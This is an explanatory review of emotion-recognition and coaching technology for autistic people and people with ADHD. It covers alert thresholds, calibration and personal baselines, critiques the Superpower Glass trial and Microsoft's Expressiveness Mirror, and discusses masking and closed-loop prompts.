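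*Prediction of Challenging Behaviors Associated with Profound Autism in a Classroom Setting* reports that 31% of alerts would have been right overall, but the figure for individual students ranged from 6.5% to 49.1%. One student had an AUROC of 0.73, but only 7% of his alerts would have been right, compared with 37% for another student whose AUROC was 0.65. The researchers attribute such differences mainly to the number and variety of each student's episodes. A family that knows only a product's average accuracy therefore can't tell how often its alerts will be right for their own child.

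### When to act

A simple rule from decision theory shows when an alert that is probably wrong is still worth acting on.

Let p be the probability that someone is distressed, C_FP the cost of a false alarm (a false positive) and C_FN the cost of a missed case (a false negative). Acting is a mistake if the person is not distressed, which has a probability of 1 − p, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C_FP. Doing nothing is a mistake if the person is distressed, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. Acting is better when:

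p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

Adding p × C_FP to both sides and dividing by the sum of the two costs gives:

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The threshold for acting depends only on how bad a false alarm is relative to a missed case. If a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.2. If a false alarm is twice as bad as a missed case, the threshold is 2 / (2 + 1), or about 0.67.

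An alert from the detector in the table means an 11% chance of agitation, which is below even the lower of these thresholds. Acting on that alert alone makes sense only if you think a missed case is more than eight times as bad as a false alarm. That view might be reasonable if the child seriously injures herself when agitated and the response is to turn down the music, but it would be hard to justify if the response is to take her out of the room.

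The rule assumes that acting prevents all the harm of a missed case. If a breathing exercise prevents only half of that harm, a missed case that was four times as bad as a false alarm counts as only twice as bad, and the threshold for acting rises from 0.2 to 0.33. If the exercise prevents none of the harm, it isn't worth triggering at any probability.

People can also disagree about how bad each kind of error is. Suppose a ten-year-old autistic boy sometimes bangs his head when upset. At home, his parents respond to an alert by offering him headphones. They think a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm, so they set the alert threshold at 0.2. At school, staff respond by taking him to a quiet room. They think a false alarm is about as bad as a missed case, so they choose 0.5. The boy hates leaving while his classmates watch. He thinks a false alarm is twice as bad as a missed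 case, so he would choose 0.67.

If the probability of distress is 0.4, the system acts only under the parents' setting. At 0.6, it would also act under the school's setting, against the boy's wishes. The parents, the school and the boy have all applied the rule correctly, but the rule doesn't determine whose weighing of the harms should count.

The classroom researchers think a low threshold for alerts may be defensible in special education, where they consider the harm from a false alert, such as distracting a teacher, small compared with an injury. They also recognise that teachers may start to ignore a system that is wrong too often (alert fatigue). But their example of harm leaves out the student. If a teacher stops a boy from rocking when rocking was keeping him calm, the false alert may cause the distress it was meant to prevent.

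*Detecting Agitation Before Behavioral Escalation in Autistic Youth Through Multimodal Wearable Sensing* argues that the score threshold "belongs to the person using it", who could be a clinician, a caregiver or the wearer. The Vanderbilt team wants its software to show a score and leave the decision to that person. The paper's results also show that one threshold won't suit every child. The model gave one 13-year-old high scores even when he was calm, and a higher threshold could partly correct this. For another child, the scores barely changed between calm and agitation, so no threshold would help.

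### What a score of 0.8 means

The rule needs a probability, but many classifiers produce scores that look like probabilities but aren't. A score is calibrated if it matches how often the state occurs. For example, among moments with a score of 0.8, the person should be distressed in about 80%.

A high AUROC doesn't guarantee this, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If a developer halved every score, the AUROC would stay the same. But no score could exceed 0.5, so a watch with a threshold of 0.6 would never give an alert.

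The way developers train a model can distort its scores. Challenging behaviour was uncommon in the classroom study, so the researchers trained the model on a mixture in which that behaviour made up 40% of the examples. This is a sensible way to help a model learn about something rare, but the model may then give scores that are far too high for ordinary life, where the behaviour is less common.

Suppose a model's scores are perfectly calibrated for training data in which 40% of examples show distress, and it gives a score of 0.8. That score means odds of 4 to 1, six times the odds in the training data (2 to 3). If distress is present in only 5% of moments in real use, the odds before the reading are 1 to 19. Multiplying them by six gives 6 to 19, or a probability of 0.24. The parents in the example above should still act, because 0.24 exceeds their threshold of 0.2. But the school and the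 boy should not, although the raw score of 0.8 is above all three thresholds.

To check calibration, a developer can group readings from new recordings by score and calculate the share labelled "distressed" at each score. Developers should do this separately for autistic people and people with ADHD, because an average can hide opposite errors. For example, if 70% of the 0.5 readings for one population and 30% for the other were labelled "distressed", and each population had the same number of readings, the combined rate would be 50% and the system would look perfectly calibrated at that score.

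The check also depends on the labels. If parents supplied them, even a perfectly calibrated score of 0.8 means only that a parent would probably call the child distressed. The Vanderbilt and classroom teams report AUROCs but not calibration, so nobody could safely use their scores in the rule yet.

### Comparing people with others or with themselves

A system also needs something to compare a signal with. Suppose a girl's heart rate is 100 beats per minute, and children her age average 80 with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely values vary) of 10. Her heart rate is (100 − 80) / 10, or 2 standard deviations above average. If heart rates follow a bell curve, about 2% of children her age would have one at least that high.

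But this girl's own average is 98, with a standard deviation of 5, so a reading of 100 is only (100 − 98) / 5, or 0.4, standard deviations above it. About a third of her readings would be higher. A system that used the population average would often give false alarms for her. It could also miss distress in a boy whose heart rate had risen from his usual 65 to 85, because 85 is normal for the population.

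Personal baselines need data, which a new user doesn't have. Pomianek and Łęźniak-Seruga suggest starting with the population average and gradually giving more weight to the person's own:

baseline = w × personal average + (1 − w) × population average, where w = n / (n + k)

Here n is the number of earlier readings and k controls how quickly the system adapts. If k is 20, the girl's baseline after five readings would be 0.2 × 98 + 0.8 × 80, or 83.6. After 60 readings it would be 93.5. They also recommend a warning when someone's history is too short, so that nobody mistakes a baseline made mostly of other people's data for a personal one.

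A baseline can also make chronic distress look normal. If the girl wears the watch mainly at school and is anxious there every day, her baseline of 98 may already reflect that anxiety, and a rise to 100 would look unremarkable. This is why Pomianek and Łęźniak-Seruga insist that a baseline describes what has been usual for someone, not what is healthy for them. If her usual heart rate is high for the population, someone should find out why, even if it doesn't justify an alert.

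A system could be refined to compare readings from the same activity, such as today's sports lesson with earlier sports lessons. This could prevent false alarms caused by running, but it needs many more readings. It could also hide recurring distress that a parent wants to know about. If every maths lesson upsets a boy, today's maths lesson will look normal.

Better examples of calm may have improved the Vanderbilt results. The average AUROC was 0.776 for the eight children whose calm periods a clinician had verified, and 0.665 for the seven whose calm examples came from periods when their arousal seemed lower. With so few children, this difference could easily be due to chance.

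Personal baselines for people with ADHD would have to allow for medication. Stimulants can raise heart rate, so a baseline recorded before treatment might lead to false alarms in the first weeks of treatment. Separate baselines for days with and without medication might help, but no published study seems to have tested this for emotion recognition.

### Normative bias

In October 2026, Pomianek and Łęźniak-Seruga set out a framework whose central idea is normative bias, which means treating a person's difference from the population as enough evidence that something is wrong. A system can use population data without this bias, for example to record that a boy rocks more than 95% of children his age. It becomes biased when it infers from this that he is distressed, without any evidence of what the rocking does for him.

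A system that is equally accurate for boys and girls, or for different ethnic groups, can still have a normative bias if its developers defined success as looking more like a non-autistic child.

The classroom study raises this concern because it labels repetitive movement and jumping as challenging behaviour. But behaviour analysts chose the target behaviours for each student, and may have had good reasons that the category names don't show. The researchers also called repetitive movement "low-risk" in one analysis.

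The framework is meant to prevent normative bias by keeping different kinds of information separate. For each sensor, the system records whether a measurement exists and how reliable it is, then gives more reliable sensors more weight. For example, if the pulse signal has a reliability of 0.9 and the camera's view of the face has 0.1, the pulse gets 90% of the weight. The system compares the combined result separately with the population and with the person's own history. It also accounts for the setting, such as noise or a difficult task, and reports its uncertainty along with any probability. A separate rule then determines what the system does, using thresholds that reflect how harmful each kind of mistake would be.

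Pomianek and Łęźniak-Seruga give an invented example in which two people have the same measurement, 0.50. The population average is 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.10, so both are 1 standard deviation above it. One person's own average is 0.44 and the other's is 0.52, each with a standard deviation of 0.02. The measurement is therefore 3 standard deviations above the first person's average and 1 below the second's. Even the larger difference shows only that something has changed, not that the change is bad.

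Nobody has tested the framework on participants, and its authors did not build or train a system. They asked clinicians for informal feedback but do not count it as validation. They say it would count against their ideas if, for example, personal baselines added nothing to population data or showing uncertainty did not improve decisions. They are preparing a study of one part of the framework.

The framework was written for assessment and screening, so its use in a calming app would need separate testing. It is a useful list of questions for developers, but a company could follow all of it and still sell a product that doesn't work.

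### Declining to answer

Sometimes a system has no good basis for labelling someone either "distressed" or "calm". A child may have taken off the watch or turned away from the camera, or the system may have too little data about a new user. In the framework, a system with no usable measurement reports insufficient information. If the data are poor, it can take another measurement before anyone raises an alarm or offers reassurance. When the camera can't see a face, the system should never record the expression as neutral.

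One simple rule is to give no answer when the highest probability the model assigns to any emotion is too low. This fails when a wrong answer gets a high probability, as may happen when software labels an open mouth as surprise. Hernandez and colleagues therefore recommend that systems also detect when new data differ from their training data, such as when a model trained on people sitting still is used on a child on a trampoline.

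A system could also ask the wearer, and the threshold rule can include this option if asking is assigned its own level of harm. Suppose the harm is 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed case and 0.3 for a question, because questions are annoying too. Asking is better than doing nothing when 4p is more than 0.3, which means p is above 7.5%. It is better than acting when 1 − p is more than 0.3, which means p is below 70%. The watch should therefore ask when the probability is between 7.5% and 70%, and intervene without asking only when it is higher.

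This calculation assumes that the wearer answers correctly. Someone with alexithymia may not know the answer, and seven of the studies that Oldenburg and colleagues reviewed described people becoming less able to speak during distress. A large button or a picture might work better than a spoken question. The system shouldn't treat a missing reply as a sign of calm.

Declining to answer can also make a system look better than it is. Suppose a detector is right 90% of the time when it answers. It answers in 80% of moments for a child who sits still, but in only 30% for a child with ADHD who moves a lot. The advertised accuracy would be 90% for both, although the second child would have no reading for most of the day. Developers should report how often their systems answer for each group, as well as how often the answers are right.

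A system can also report what it measured without naming an emotion. Hernandez and colleagues suggest telling users that their body signals have changed instead of labelling them "stressed". The girl whose watch buzzed during her homework could then read "your pulse is higher than usual" and remember that she had just run upstairs. The researchers note that this works best when the information stays with the user. If the message goes to her father or her school, they may still conclude that she was upset.

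## Tools that coach people to read or show emotions

A tool that teaches people to read faces has to name an emotion, whereas a watch can show a faster pulse and let the wearer interpret it. Researchers at Stanford University built glasses that tell autistic children what emotion another person's face seems to show. A team at Microsoft used a program to show autistic adults how their own faces might look to others. In a randomised trial, the Stanford glasses clearly improved one of four scores, but that gain had disappeared six weeks later. The Microsoft team cancelled the second week of its study because the first participants mostly disliked the program.

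### How coaching glasses work

The Stanford system, Superpower Glass, ran on Google Glass and a phone. HCPLive's *Study Explores Efficacy of Wearable Tech for Children with ASD* describes its cues. When the outward-facing camera found a face, a green box lit up at the edge of the child's vision. If the software then matched the person's expression to one of eight emotions, an emoticon appeared on the glasses' display and a robotic voice named the emotion. Families could turn the voice off.

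The green box encourages the boy to look at faces, while the emoticon suggests what an expression means. The app also records each session. In IEEE Spectrum's *Upgraded Google Glass Helps Autistic Kids “See” Emotions*, the developers give the example of a boy and his mother who have a conflict in the kitchen and can later watch the video together and talk about what to do differently. (The camera films everyone the child looks at, whether or not they have agreed to it.)

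Children used the glasses for 20 minutes a few times a week for six weeks, and the developers intended them to manage without the glasses afterwards. The glasses therefore work as intended only if children still benefit after they stop wearing them.

The glasses also have to name emotions correctly. The commercial services that Kalantarian and colleagues tested in 2020 recognised smiles far better than anger or sadness. If the glasses had the same weakness, a child could hear the wrong word for the expressions that matter most in an argument. A child who finds faces hard to read would have trouble noticing the mistake.

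### The Stanford trial

The team first sent the glasses home with 14 families. Twelve reported that their child made more eye contact, and the children's scores for social skills improved, according to *Exploratory study examining the at-home feasibility of a wearable tool* (2018). The study had no comparison group, so the children might have improved without the glasses.

The randomised trial, by Catalin Voss and colleagues, appeared in *JAMA Pediatrics* in March 2019. It enrolled 71 autistic children aged 6 to 12, 89% of them boys. All were already receiving applied behaviour analysis (ABA), a common therapy that teaches skills through reinforcement. The researchers assigned 40 children to use the glasses as well and 31 to continue with ABA alone. *Tech firm’s ‘Superpower Glass’ for autism not so super, experts say* (Furfaro, 2019) reports that the team asked for four sessions a week, three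 with a parent and one with the therapist, for a total of eight hours over the six weeks, but that the children completed about half of that on average.

HealthExec's *AI-driven wearable acts as social guide for children with autism* names the four main outcomes:

| Outcome | How it works | Glasses compared with ABA alone after six weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Vineland socialisation score | Parents describe the child's everyday social skills | 4.58 points better (p = 0.005) |
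| Social Responsiveness Scale | Parents rate social difficulties associated with autism | Better, but not significantly |
| Emotion Guessing Game | The child names emotions that an examiner acts out | Better, but not significantly |
| NEPSY-II | The child takes a standard test of recognising emotions | Better, but not significantly |

The Stanford team tested four outcomes. Accepting any p-value below 0.05 would have given them up to a 20% chance of at least one false positive if the treatment did nothing, so they divided 0.05 by four and required a p-value below 0.0125. Only the Vineland result, a gain of 4.58 points, met that threshold. The general population averages 100 on the Vineland scale with a standard deviation of 15, so the gain is about 0.3 standard deviations, which is modest but might be noticeable to a family.

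Parents supplied the Vineland answers and knew whether their child had the glasses. Rebecca Jones, a neuroscientist at Weill Cornell Medicine, told Furfaro that seeing a child in the glasses might have changed how parents perceived the child's behaviour. Her research had found that simply taking part in a study influences what parents report. The children's scores on the two emotion-recognition tests, which depended less on parents' impressions, did not improve significantly.

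The comparison group also received no substitute for the glasses. Children in the treatment group had extra sessions of games and conversation with a parent, which could have helped them socially even with the software switched off. A fairer comparison would have given the other children the same games and glasses that displayed no emotion cues.

Of the 71 children, 19 dropped out before the treatment phase ended and another 16 before the end of follow-up. Jonathan Green, a child psychiatrist at the University of Manchester, suggested that some children may have found the glasses uncomfortable or felt they interfered with natural interaction. The researchers analysed the children in their originally assigned groups, which is good practice but doesn't make up for the missing scores.

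Six weeks after treatment, the gain on the Vineland had disappeared. HealthExec reports that scores on the Social Responsiveness Scale and the Emotion Guessing Game had risen further, but by then the comparison group had also started using the glasses, so there was no longer a group without them for comparison. The researchers said they could not rule out a practice effect, in which people do better on a test because they have taken it before.

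Voss and colleagues also did not register the trial until June 2018, two months after the last participant's final visit. The registry entry, which Syfrah (2018) reproduces, lists three primary outcomes and puts NEPSY-II among the secondary ones, whereas the published paper lists four primary outcomes. The Vineland result would pass the stricter threshold either way, but readers can't tell from such a late entry whether the team chose its primary outcomes in advance.

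The results justified a second, larger trial with a proper comparison group, but not a claim that the glasses work. The trial was small, and the researchers estimated that it may have needed twice as many children, so the three non-significant results don't show that the glasses failed. Children who used them for only half the recommended time may also have benefited less. HealthExec puts the cost of the recommended amount of ABA, the alternative, at $40,000 to $60,000 per child per year, with waiting lists of up to 18 months, so even a small benefit from a cheap device at home could be worth having.

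### What became of the glasses

Stanford had already given an exclusive licence to Cognoa, a company founded by Dennis Wall, the trial's principal investigator. Muoio reported in *Stanford Medicine licenses Google Glass-based autism tech to Cognoa* that the company planned to move the system to more widely available platforms such as iOS or Android. The US Food and Drug Administration had granted the system "breakthrough" status, which speeds up review but is not approval.

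No consumer version of the glasses seems to be on sale. Google stopped selling its last Glass headset on 15 March 2023 and ended support that September, according to its *Glass Enterprise Edition Announcement FAQ* (2023). In a PR Newswire release, Cognoa describes its work as evaluating children for developmental conditions, and the product it names is Canvas Dx, a diagnostic aid for autism. Stanford University's undated project page describes the glasses as a study device that families try during an appointment.

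No one seems to have published the larger trial either. Veeva's *Investigation of Mechanisms of Action in Superpower Glass* lists a later randomised study that compares two versions of the system to find out whether looking at faces or recognising emotions matters more. This is worth testing because the first trial couldn't separate the two. But the study enrolled only 20 participants, too few to detect anything except a very large difference.

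*Digital Horizons*, a 2025 review of augmented reality for autistic people, lists several studies of similar smart glasses by other teams from 2017 and 2018, including a controlled study of a system called Empowered Brain in a school. Some of this evidence is very weak. *The Effectiveness of an Augmented Reality-Based Early Intervention Program Using Interactive Games* describes a case study in which one 13-year-old improved on parts of the Social Responsiveness Scale after 16 ten-minute sessions over three weeks, but that improvement could have had many causes.

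There is even less evidence for ADHD. The developers of Empowered Brain looked at ADHD-related symptoms in eight users, but all eight were autistic. No published trial seems to have tested whether emotion-naming glasses help people who have ADHD but are not autistic. Bozkurt and colleagues found that children with ADHD had trouble recognising anger and disgust, so there might be some demand for such tools. However, a child who misses an angry look because he is distracted may need quite different help from one who sees it but can't interpret it. A display that flashes emoticons during a conversation could make the distraction worse.

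### From test scores to daily life

Research on technology that trains emotional skills looks much more encouraging if you read only the averages. *Information Technology-Based Intervention on the Socio-Emotional Competence of Individuals with Autism* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) combined 32 results from 25 studies and found an average difference of 0.897 standard deviations (Hedges' g) between people who had the training and those who didn't. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who had the training did better than about 82% of those who didn't.

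The average effect was 0.805 for recognising emotions and 0.780 for regulating them, but I would treat both figures as approximate. Eight of the 20 results on recognition were not significant, and a statistical test pointed to publication bias, where studies with disappointing results are less likely to be published, which makes the average too high. The paper also counts its studies inconsistently, giving the total as 25 in some places and 28 in others, and at one point it says that 15 went into the meta-analysis.

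Most of the tools in these studies were also very different from the Stanford glasses. They included phone games, virtual reality, videos and robots, and many don't need to detect anyone's emotions. Most participants were children, and only two of the studies involved people whom Liu and colleagues class as having a low level of functioning. A meta-analysis limited to games for autistic children and teenagers, *Efficacy of gamified digital health interventions for children and adolescents with autism* (2025), found a smaller effect on emotional skills, 0.56, across ten studies with 537 participants. Neither average is much use for judging software that reads faces.

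*Enhancing Emotional Intelligence in Autism Spectrum Disorder Through Intervention* (2025) describes varied results for *The Transporters*, a DVD that teaches children to recognise emotions. In Australia, children who watched it got better at recognising emotions, but the improvement did not last.

*Assessing the effectiveness of multi-session online emotion recognition training in autistic adults* (Reed, Bastiani and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest test of whether these skills carry over. The study included 184 adults who identified as autistic, fewer than half of whom reported a formal diagnosis. One group saw computer-generated faces and chose from six emotion words, trying again until they were right. The other group did the same exercise with coloured rectangles and the names of colours. The Stanford trial lacked this kind of comparison.

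After four sessions, the group that practised on faces had improved from 67% to 81% on a test of 48 expressions, while the other group had gone from 67% to 69%. The practice group also did better when participants saw a new face (78% against 72%) and when they retook the test two weeks later (79% against 71%), though by smaller margins.

The participants who practised on faces did not improve more than the other group on ten questions about social skills. Reed and colleagues note that most earlier studies also found no improvement in social skills after emotion training. The participants who practised on faces rated their improvement in recognising emotions at 47 out of 100 two weeks later, compared with 33 in the other group. But the other group had spent four sessions naming colours, so they could probably guess that they hadn't had the real training.

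Two weeks is a short time for someone's social life to change, and the ten questions came from a questionnaire about autistic traits, which may not be sensitive to such changes. But the skill also might not transfer, because the test showed a still face for 150 milliseconds and offered six possible answers. At a family dinner, faces move and people talk over each other, and someone who correctly sees that an aunt is annoyed still has to work out why and what to say. Connie Kasari, a psychologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Furfaro something similar about the Stanford glasses. She said most autistic children can recognise emotions but struggle to interpret them in context and decide what to do.

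It is also unclear whether autistic people care about the scores that researchers try to improve. On the Social Responsiveness Scale, a child's score improves when the child shows fewer of the social difficulties associated with autism, whether or not the child is any happier. The four main outcomes in the Stanford trial did not include children's own reports of whether they had more friends or found conversation less tiring. Reed and colleagues call for future studies to use measures that autistic people consider useful.

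### Microsoft's expressiveness mirror

Microsoft researchers began by interviewing 22 autistic adults about what they needed in video calls. Many found the calls stressful, partly because of the effort of interpreting other people's faces and managing their own expressions. *Lessons Learned in Designing AI for Autistic Adults* (Begel, Tang and colleagues, 2020) describes what the team built next and why it went wrong.

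The Expressiveness Mirror program analysed the user's face during a call and showed them how a non-autistic person might interpret it. Someone who learned that they looked sad could change their expression or explain that they were fine. The team knew that the software made mistakes, so they showed the results only to the user, who could ignore any that were wrong.

Before building the tool, the team ran a "Wizard of Oz" test, in which a person does the job that software will do later. A designer labelled the expressions in five recorded conversations between non-autistic actors, using emojis, text or a coloured glow around the face. Five autistic adults watched the recordings. They were enthusiastic about the idea (one said, "1000% I want this"), and all of them preferred the emojis.

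Five months later, the team had a working version. The software estimated the likelihood that the user's face showed each of six emotions, averaged over five seconds. Each emotion's emoji grew larger and brighter as its estimate rose, with no more than two lit at once. A white bar below the video showed how much expression of any kind the software had detected over the past minute.

The team planned to test this with 21 autistic adults. Each would have two ten-minute video calls, one with the mirror and one without, with a non-autistic person working for the researchers. That person steered the conversation towards subjects that might make the participant happy, sad, surprised or angry. After seven participants gave mostly negative feedback, the team called off the second week.

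Some of the complaints were about accuracy. One participant said that "Happy was lighting up all the time", and another was distracted when the happy and sad emojis lit up together. Averaging over five seconds could produce that combination if someone smiled and then frowned. Participants could mostly interpret the six basic emotions without help, and were more interested in stress, confusion, frustration and sarcasm.

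The more serious problem was that participants thought the mirror was meant to show what they really felt, when the team had designed it to show how they might look to other people. Some dwelt on why it was wrong, while others began to doubt their understanding of their own emotions. That is worrying because alexithymia is common among the people the tool is for. A label reading "you may look sad to others" would have been clearer than a sad emoji beside the user's face, though the team did not test one.

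The mirror also probably didn't show how participants looked to others. Begel and colleagues write that people often mistakenly think autistic people look angry in conversation, yet the anger emoji rarely lit up. The autistic participants kept a neutral expression more than the caller did. The researchers suggest that people may mistake a long neutral expression for suppressed anger, which software that analyses only the face would miss. If they are right, the mirror could show no anger while the person on the other end of the call thought the user was angry.

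A test of one 2020 prototype with seven people can't settle whether such a tool could work. The enthusiastic participants in the earlier test were different people who had watched actors' faces instead of their own, so the software wasn't the only reason the reaction changed. A current AI model could use the words of a conversation as well as the face, which might help with confusion or sarcasm. But the team's main conclusion should hold for newer models too. A human imitating software makes different mistakes from the software, so developers need to test a working version before they trust people's enthusiasm.

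Begel and colleagues also criticized themselves for having no autistic people on the design team, and began setting up an autistic advisory board. Autistic people had been able to react to the team's ideas in interviews or prototype tests, but not to decide which ideas the team pursued.

### Does coaching teach people to camouflage?

One participant in the Microsoft study noticed that the caller's white bar was much longer than hers and asked, "Am I supposed to be more expressive?" If she had then forced herself to smile through every call, using the tool would have taught her to camouflage.

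*Fix the Feeling, Not the Face*, a post by an autistic writer on the blog Autism Answers Back, criticizes the studies in Liu and colleagues' meta-analysis for treating conformity to non-autistic norms as success, so that an autistic person who masks well enough counts as improved. The writer argues that a tool that teaches a child to smile on cue, without checking whether the child feels safe, does not support the child. The writer also says that masking does serious harm, but gives no data on it.

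Surveys generally find that autistic people who camouflage more also report more anxiety and depression. Camouflaging could cause this, since it is tiring and can leave people feeling that nobody knows them. Anxious people may also camouflage more because they fear rejection, and bullying could lead to both camouflaging and poor mental health. A survey taken at one time can't distinguish these explanations. Following people for several years would help show which came first.

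Even if camouflaging harms people, coaching tools may not increase it. No published trial seems to have measured whether they do. The registry entry for the Stanford trial lists a checklist of emotional and behavioural problems among the secondary outcomes, but no measure of camouflaging. Researchers could easily add a camouflaging questionnaire to future trials and follow participants for a year.

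The objection applies more strongly to some tools than others. A mirror that measures how expressive someone looks encourages them to perform. Glasses that indicate when a friend looks upset don't require the wearer to change their own face, although the wearer may feel pressure to react to every cue. Reed and colleagues acknowledge criticism that social-skills training can leave people feeling unable to be authentic, even though the training exercise in their study only involved recognising expressions.

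### The double empathy problem

Coaching autistic people also assumes that they are the ones who need to learn. The autistic sociologist Damian Milton challenged this assumption in 2012 with the idea of the double empathy problem, which holds that autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other because each has trouble interpreting the other.

When an autistic person and someone else misread each other, almost all the tools in this field would train only the autistic person. Suppose an autistic woman doesn't notice that her colleague is impatient, and the colleague takes her neutral expression for boredom. Emotion-recognition glasses might alert her to the impatience, but the colleague would still think she was bored. She could learn to look more interested, which would mean camouflaging, or the colleague could learn that a neutral face doesn't mean boredom.

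Telling the colleague that the woman is autistic probably wouldn't be enough, since knowing who was autistic made little difference to the observers in Foster et al.'s study. The colleague may need practice with autistic people's expressions, or just with this woman's.

Autistic observers can misread autistic faces too, so misunderstandings don't occur only between autistic and non-autistic people. Reed and colleagues cite several meta-analyses in which autistic people had difficulty recognising emotions in general. Some of this may reflect alexithymia, or the use of non-autistic faces in the tests, but a person can have a real difficulty and also be misunderstood by others. Nobody has worked out how much each problem contributes to a typical misunderstanding, so it's unclear how much of the cause would be missed by training only one side.

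Developers should therefore build tools for the colleague too. Reed and colleagues say their exercise will form part of a larger toolkit, designed with autistic people, to encourage mutual understanding. A school could have non-autistic pupils practise recognising autistic classmates' expressions, with those classmates' agreement, and measure whether the two groups get on better.

### Adults who want the help

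Some autistic people want help reading faces, and the double empathy problem is not a good reason to refuse them. An autistic man with a job interview tomorrow can't teach the interviewer to understand him better. He may reasonably decide that using a tool that privately alerts him when the interviewer looks confused is worth the effort, much as someone might learn a few phrases before a trip abroad.

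Some people want these tools, but it's easy to overestimate the demand. Even after their disappointing experience with the mirror, participants in the Microsoft study wanted the team to build a version that would interpret the other person's face. Begel and colleagues were wary, partly because that person might not know what the software was inferring about them. They also noted that participants were responding to a description, and descriptions had misled the team before. In Reed and colleagues' study, people who had practised on faces rated the usefulness of such training for autistic people at 69 out of 100. Those who had only named colours rated it at 68, so the ratings may reflect the appeal of the idea more than the training itself.

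The man's choice to use the tool may not be entirely free if employers reject people who seem unexpressive, but taking it away would leave him with the same employers and one fewer option. It makes more sense to let him choose and to press employers to stop judging candidates by their faces. He should also know how often the software is wrong, especially about anger and sadness, and be able to turn off any cue he finds distracting or insulting.

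This argument is much weaker for a seven-year-old whose parents and therapist have chosen the glasses. Children can enjoy the games, and parents make many decisions about a child's education without proof that each lesson will work. But a child may not realise that the glasses can be wrong, or that it's okay to dislike them. With such weak evidence, a child who takes the glasses off shouldn't have to put them back on.

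## Systems that respond automatically to detected emotion

Coaching tools suggest what a face may show and let the wearer decide how to respond. Other systems also select a response, such as a breathing exercise or a chatbot message, and deliver it before anyone asks for help. Most of these systems are prototypes, and researchers have tested very few with autistic people or people with ADHD.

### How a closed loop works

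These systems detect a person's emotional state, choose a response, deliver it, then measure the state again and use the result to determine what happens next. Engineers call this repeating cycle a closed loop. A thermostat works the same way, turning the heating on when a room is cold and off once it has warmed up.

*Calmables* (Zitz, Inoue and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a simple loop for relaxation. A ring measures the wearer's pulse and sends it to a phone, which estimates their heart rate and compares it with a baseline. If the rate passes a threshold, the phone switches on an infrared source in an earpiece, which warms the ear. A dashboard shows the baseline and threshold, and the wearer can also control the warmth by hand. The system is meant for general relaxation, not specifically for autistic people or people with ADHD.

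The earpiece is meant to make someone feel relaxed, but the ring measures only their pulse, whereas a thermostat measures the same thing it controls. The person's pulse could fall while they still feel awful, or stay high while they feel much better.

The response can come from a fixed rule, as with the earpiece, or from a prewritten list, as with the calming strategies in Torrado and colleagues' smartwatch. In newer prototypes, a language model writes a new reply each time.

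### When a prompt causes the stress it detects

Suppose the girl with the smartwatch has run upstairs again and sat down to her maths homework. Her heart rate is 118 beats per minute, up from its usual 85, and the watch buzzes whenever a reading is more than 20 beats above usual. If nothing disturbed her, the excess would halve every two minutes. But she hates interruptions, so each buzz adds 12 beats to the next reading.

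| Minutes | Heart rate with no prompts | Heart rate with a buzz at every reading above 105 | Heart rate with at least four minutes between buzzes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 118 | 118, buzz | 118, buzz |
| 2 | 102 | 114, buzz | 114 |
| 4 | 93 | 111, buzz | 99 |
| 6 | 89 | 110, buzz | 92 |
| 8 | 87 | 110, buzz | 89 |

Without the watch, her heart rate would have fallen below the threshold in two minutes. Instead, the watch buzzes at every high reading, which keeps her heart rate above the threshold even after the effect of running has worn off. The app records a long episode of distress, which her father can read that evening.

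The arithmetic shows when this happens. Let x be the number of beats above her usual rate, r the share that remains at the next reading, and a the number that each buzz adds. Her heart rate stops changing when x = rx + a, which gives:

x = a / (1 − r)

Here that is 12 / (1 − 0.5), or 24 beats, which is above the threshold of 20, so the buzzing continues indefinitely. If each buzz added only 8 beats, her heart rate would settle towards 16 beats above normal, and the watch would stop after three buzzes. A system that responded to each failure with something stronger, such as a louder sound or a call to her father, would make the problem worse.

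The numbers are invented, and no published study seems to have measured how often this happens to autistic people or people with ADHD. A developer could easily guard against it by requiring a few minutes between prompts, as in the last column, or by making the watch stop if two prompts in a row haven't helped. But then a child who really is distressed, and who likes the breathing exercise, has to wait for the next one.

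Measuring again can also make a useless response look effective. If the girl hadn't noticed the buzz, her heart rate would still have dropped from 118 to 102 in two minutes, and the software would have counted the prompt as a success. A system that learns from its results could rate an exercise more and more highly even though it does nothing. To find out whether a prompt works, the developer has to withhold it at random on some occasions and compare the results.

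### A therapy robot with people in control

Researchers in the EMBOA project are working towards a social robot that would perceive an autistic child's emotions and respond in real time, a process they call an affective loop. If a child became bored or frustrated, for example, the robot could switch to a playful activity. Automating these responses would let the therapist spend less time operating the robot and more attending to the child.

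The project's *Guidelines for Emotion Recognition in Robot-Supported Interventions in Autism* (Wrobel, Bartl-Pokorny and colleagues, 2026) draw on literature reviews and on sessions with 65 autistic children aged 2 to 12, only six of them girls. Twenty-two of the children were in the United Kingdom, 20 in Turkey, 15 in North Macedonia and 8 in Poland. They sang, made animal noises and copied poses with Kaspar, a humanoid robot from the University of Hertfordshire, while cameras, microphones, an eye tracker and a wristband recorded them.

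Researchers controlled Kaspar throughout, in another "Wizard of Oz" arrangement, and the project developed its emotion-recognition software separately. When a child seemed distressed, angry or shy, the adults shortened the session or skipped an activity. Because people both detected the emotions and responded to them, the sessions cannot show how well software would do either.

The final version of their advice has 44 practical guidelines. The first is that the equipment should fit the child and the therapy, not the other way round. Another is that the child must be able to stop at any point. Several concern less obvious trade-offs. Software is more likely to detect anger when the camera is high above the face, and surprise when it is low. Extra sensors fill gaps in the data, but they also give a child more reasons to refuse to take part. Wrobel and colleagues cite a study in which only 70%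 of children agreed to wear electrodes on their faces.

The evaluation tested whether people could understand the guidelines, not whether following them helps children. On a five-point scale, 48 master's and PhD students on the project's own training course rated the first version an average of 4.57 for being understandable and 3.99 for being applicable. The guidelines on how autistic children express emotions scored lowest for applicability, at 3.52. Three experts then rated a revised version highly, but all three belonged to the project and had taken part in the sessions. Their feedback included the complaint that the guidelines on autistic children's emotions describe the difficulties but not what to do about them.

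That gap reflects the state of the technology. According to the paper, "reliable and robust solutions are not developed yet" for autistic children. A robot may still be useful without recognising emotions. Wrobel and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 12 randomised trials in which robot-supported therapy improved autistic children's social functioning but not their emotional functioning.

### Chatbots and stress-detecting wearables

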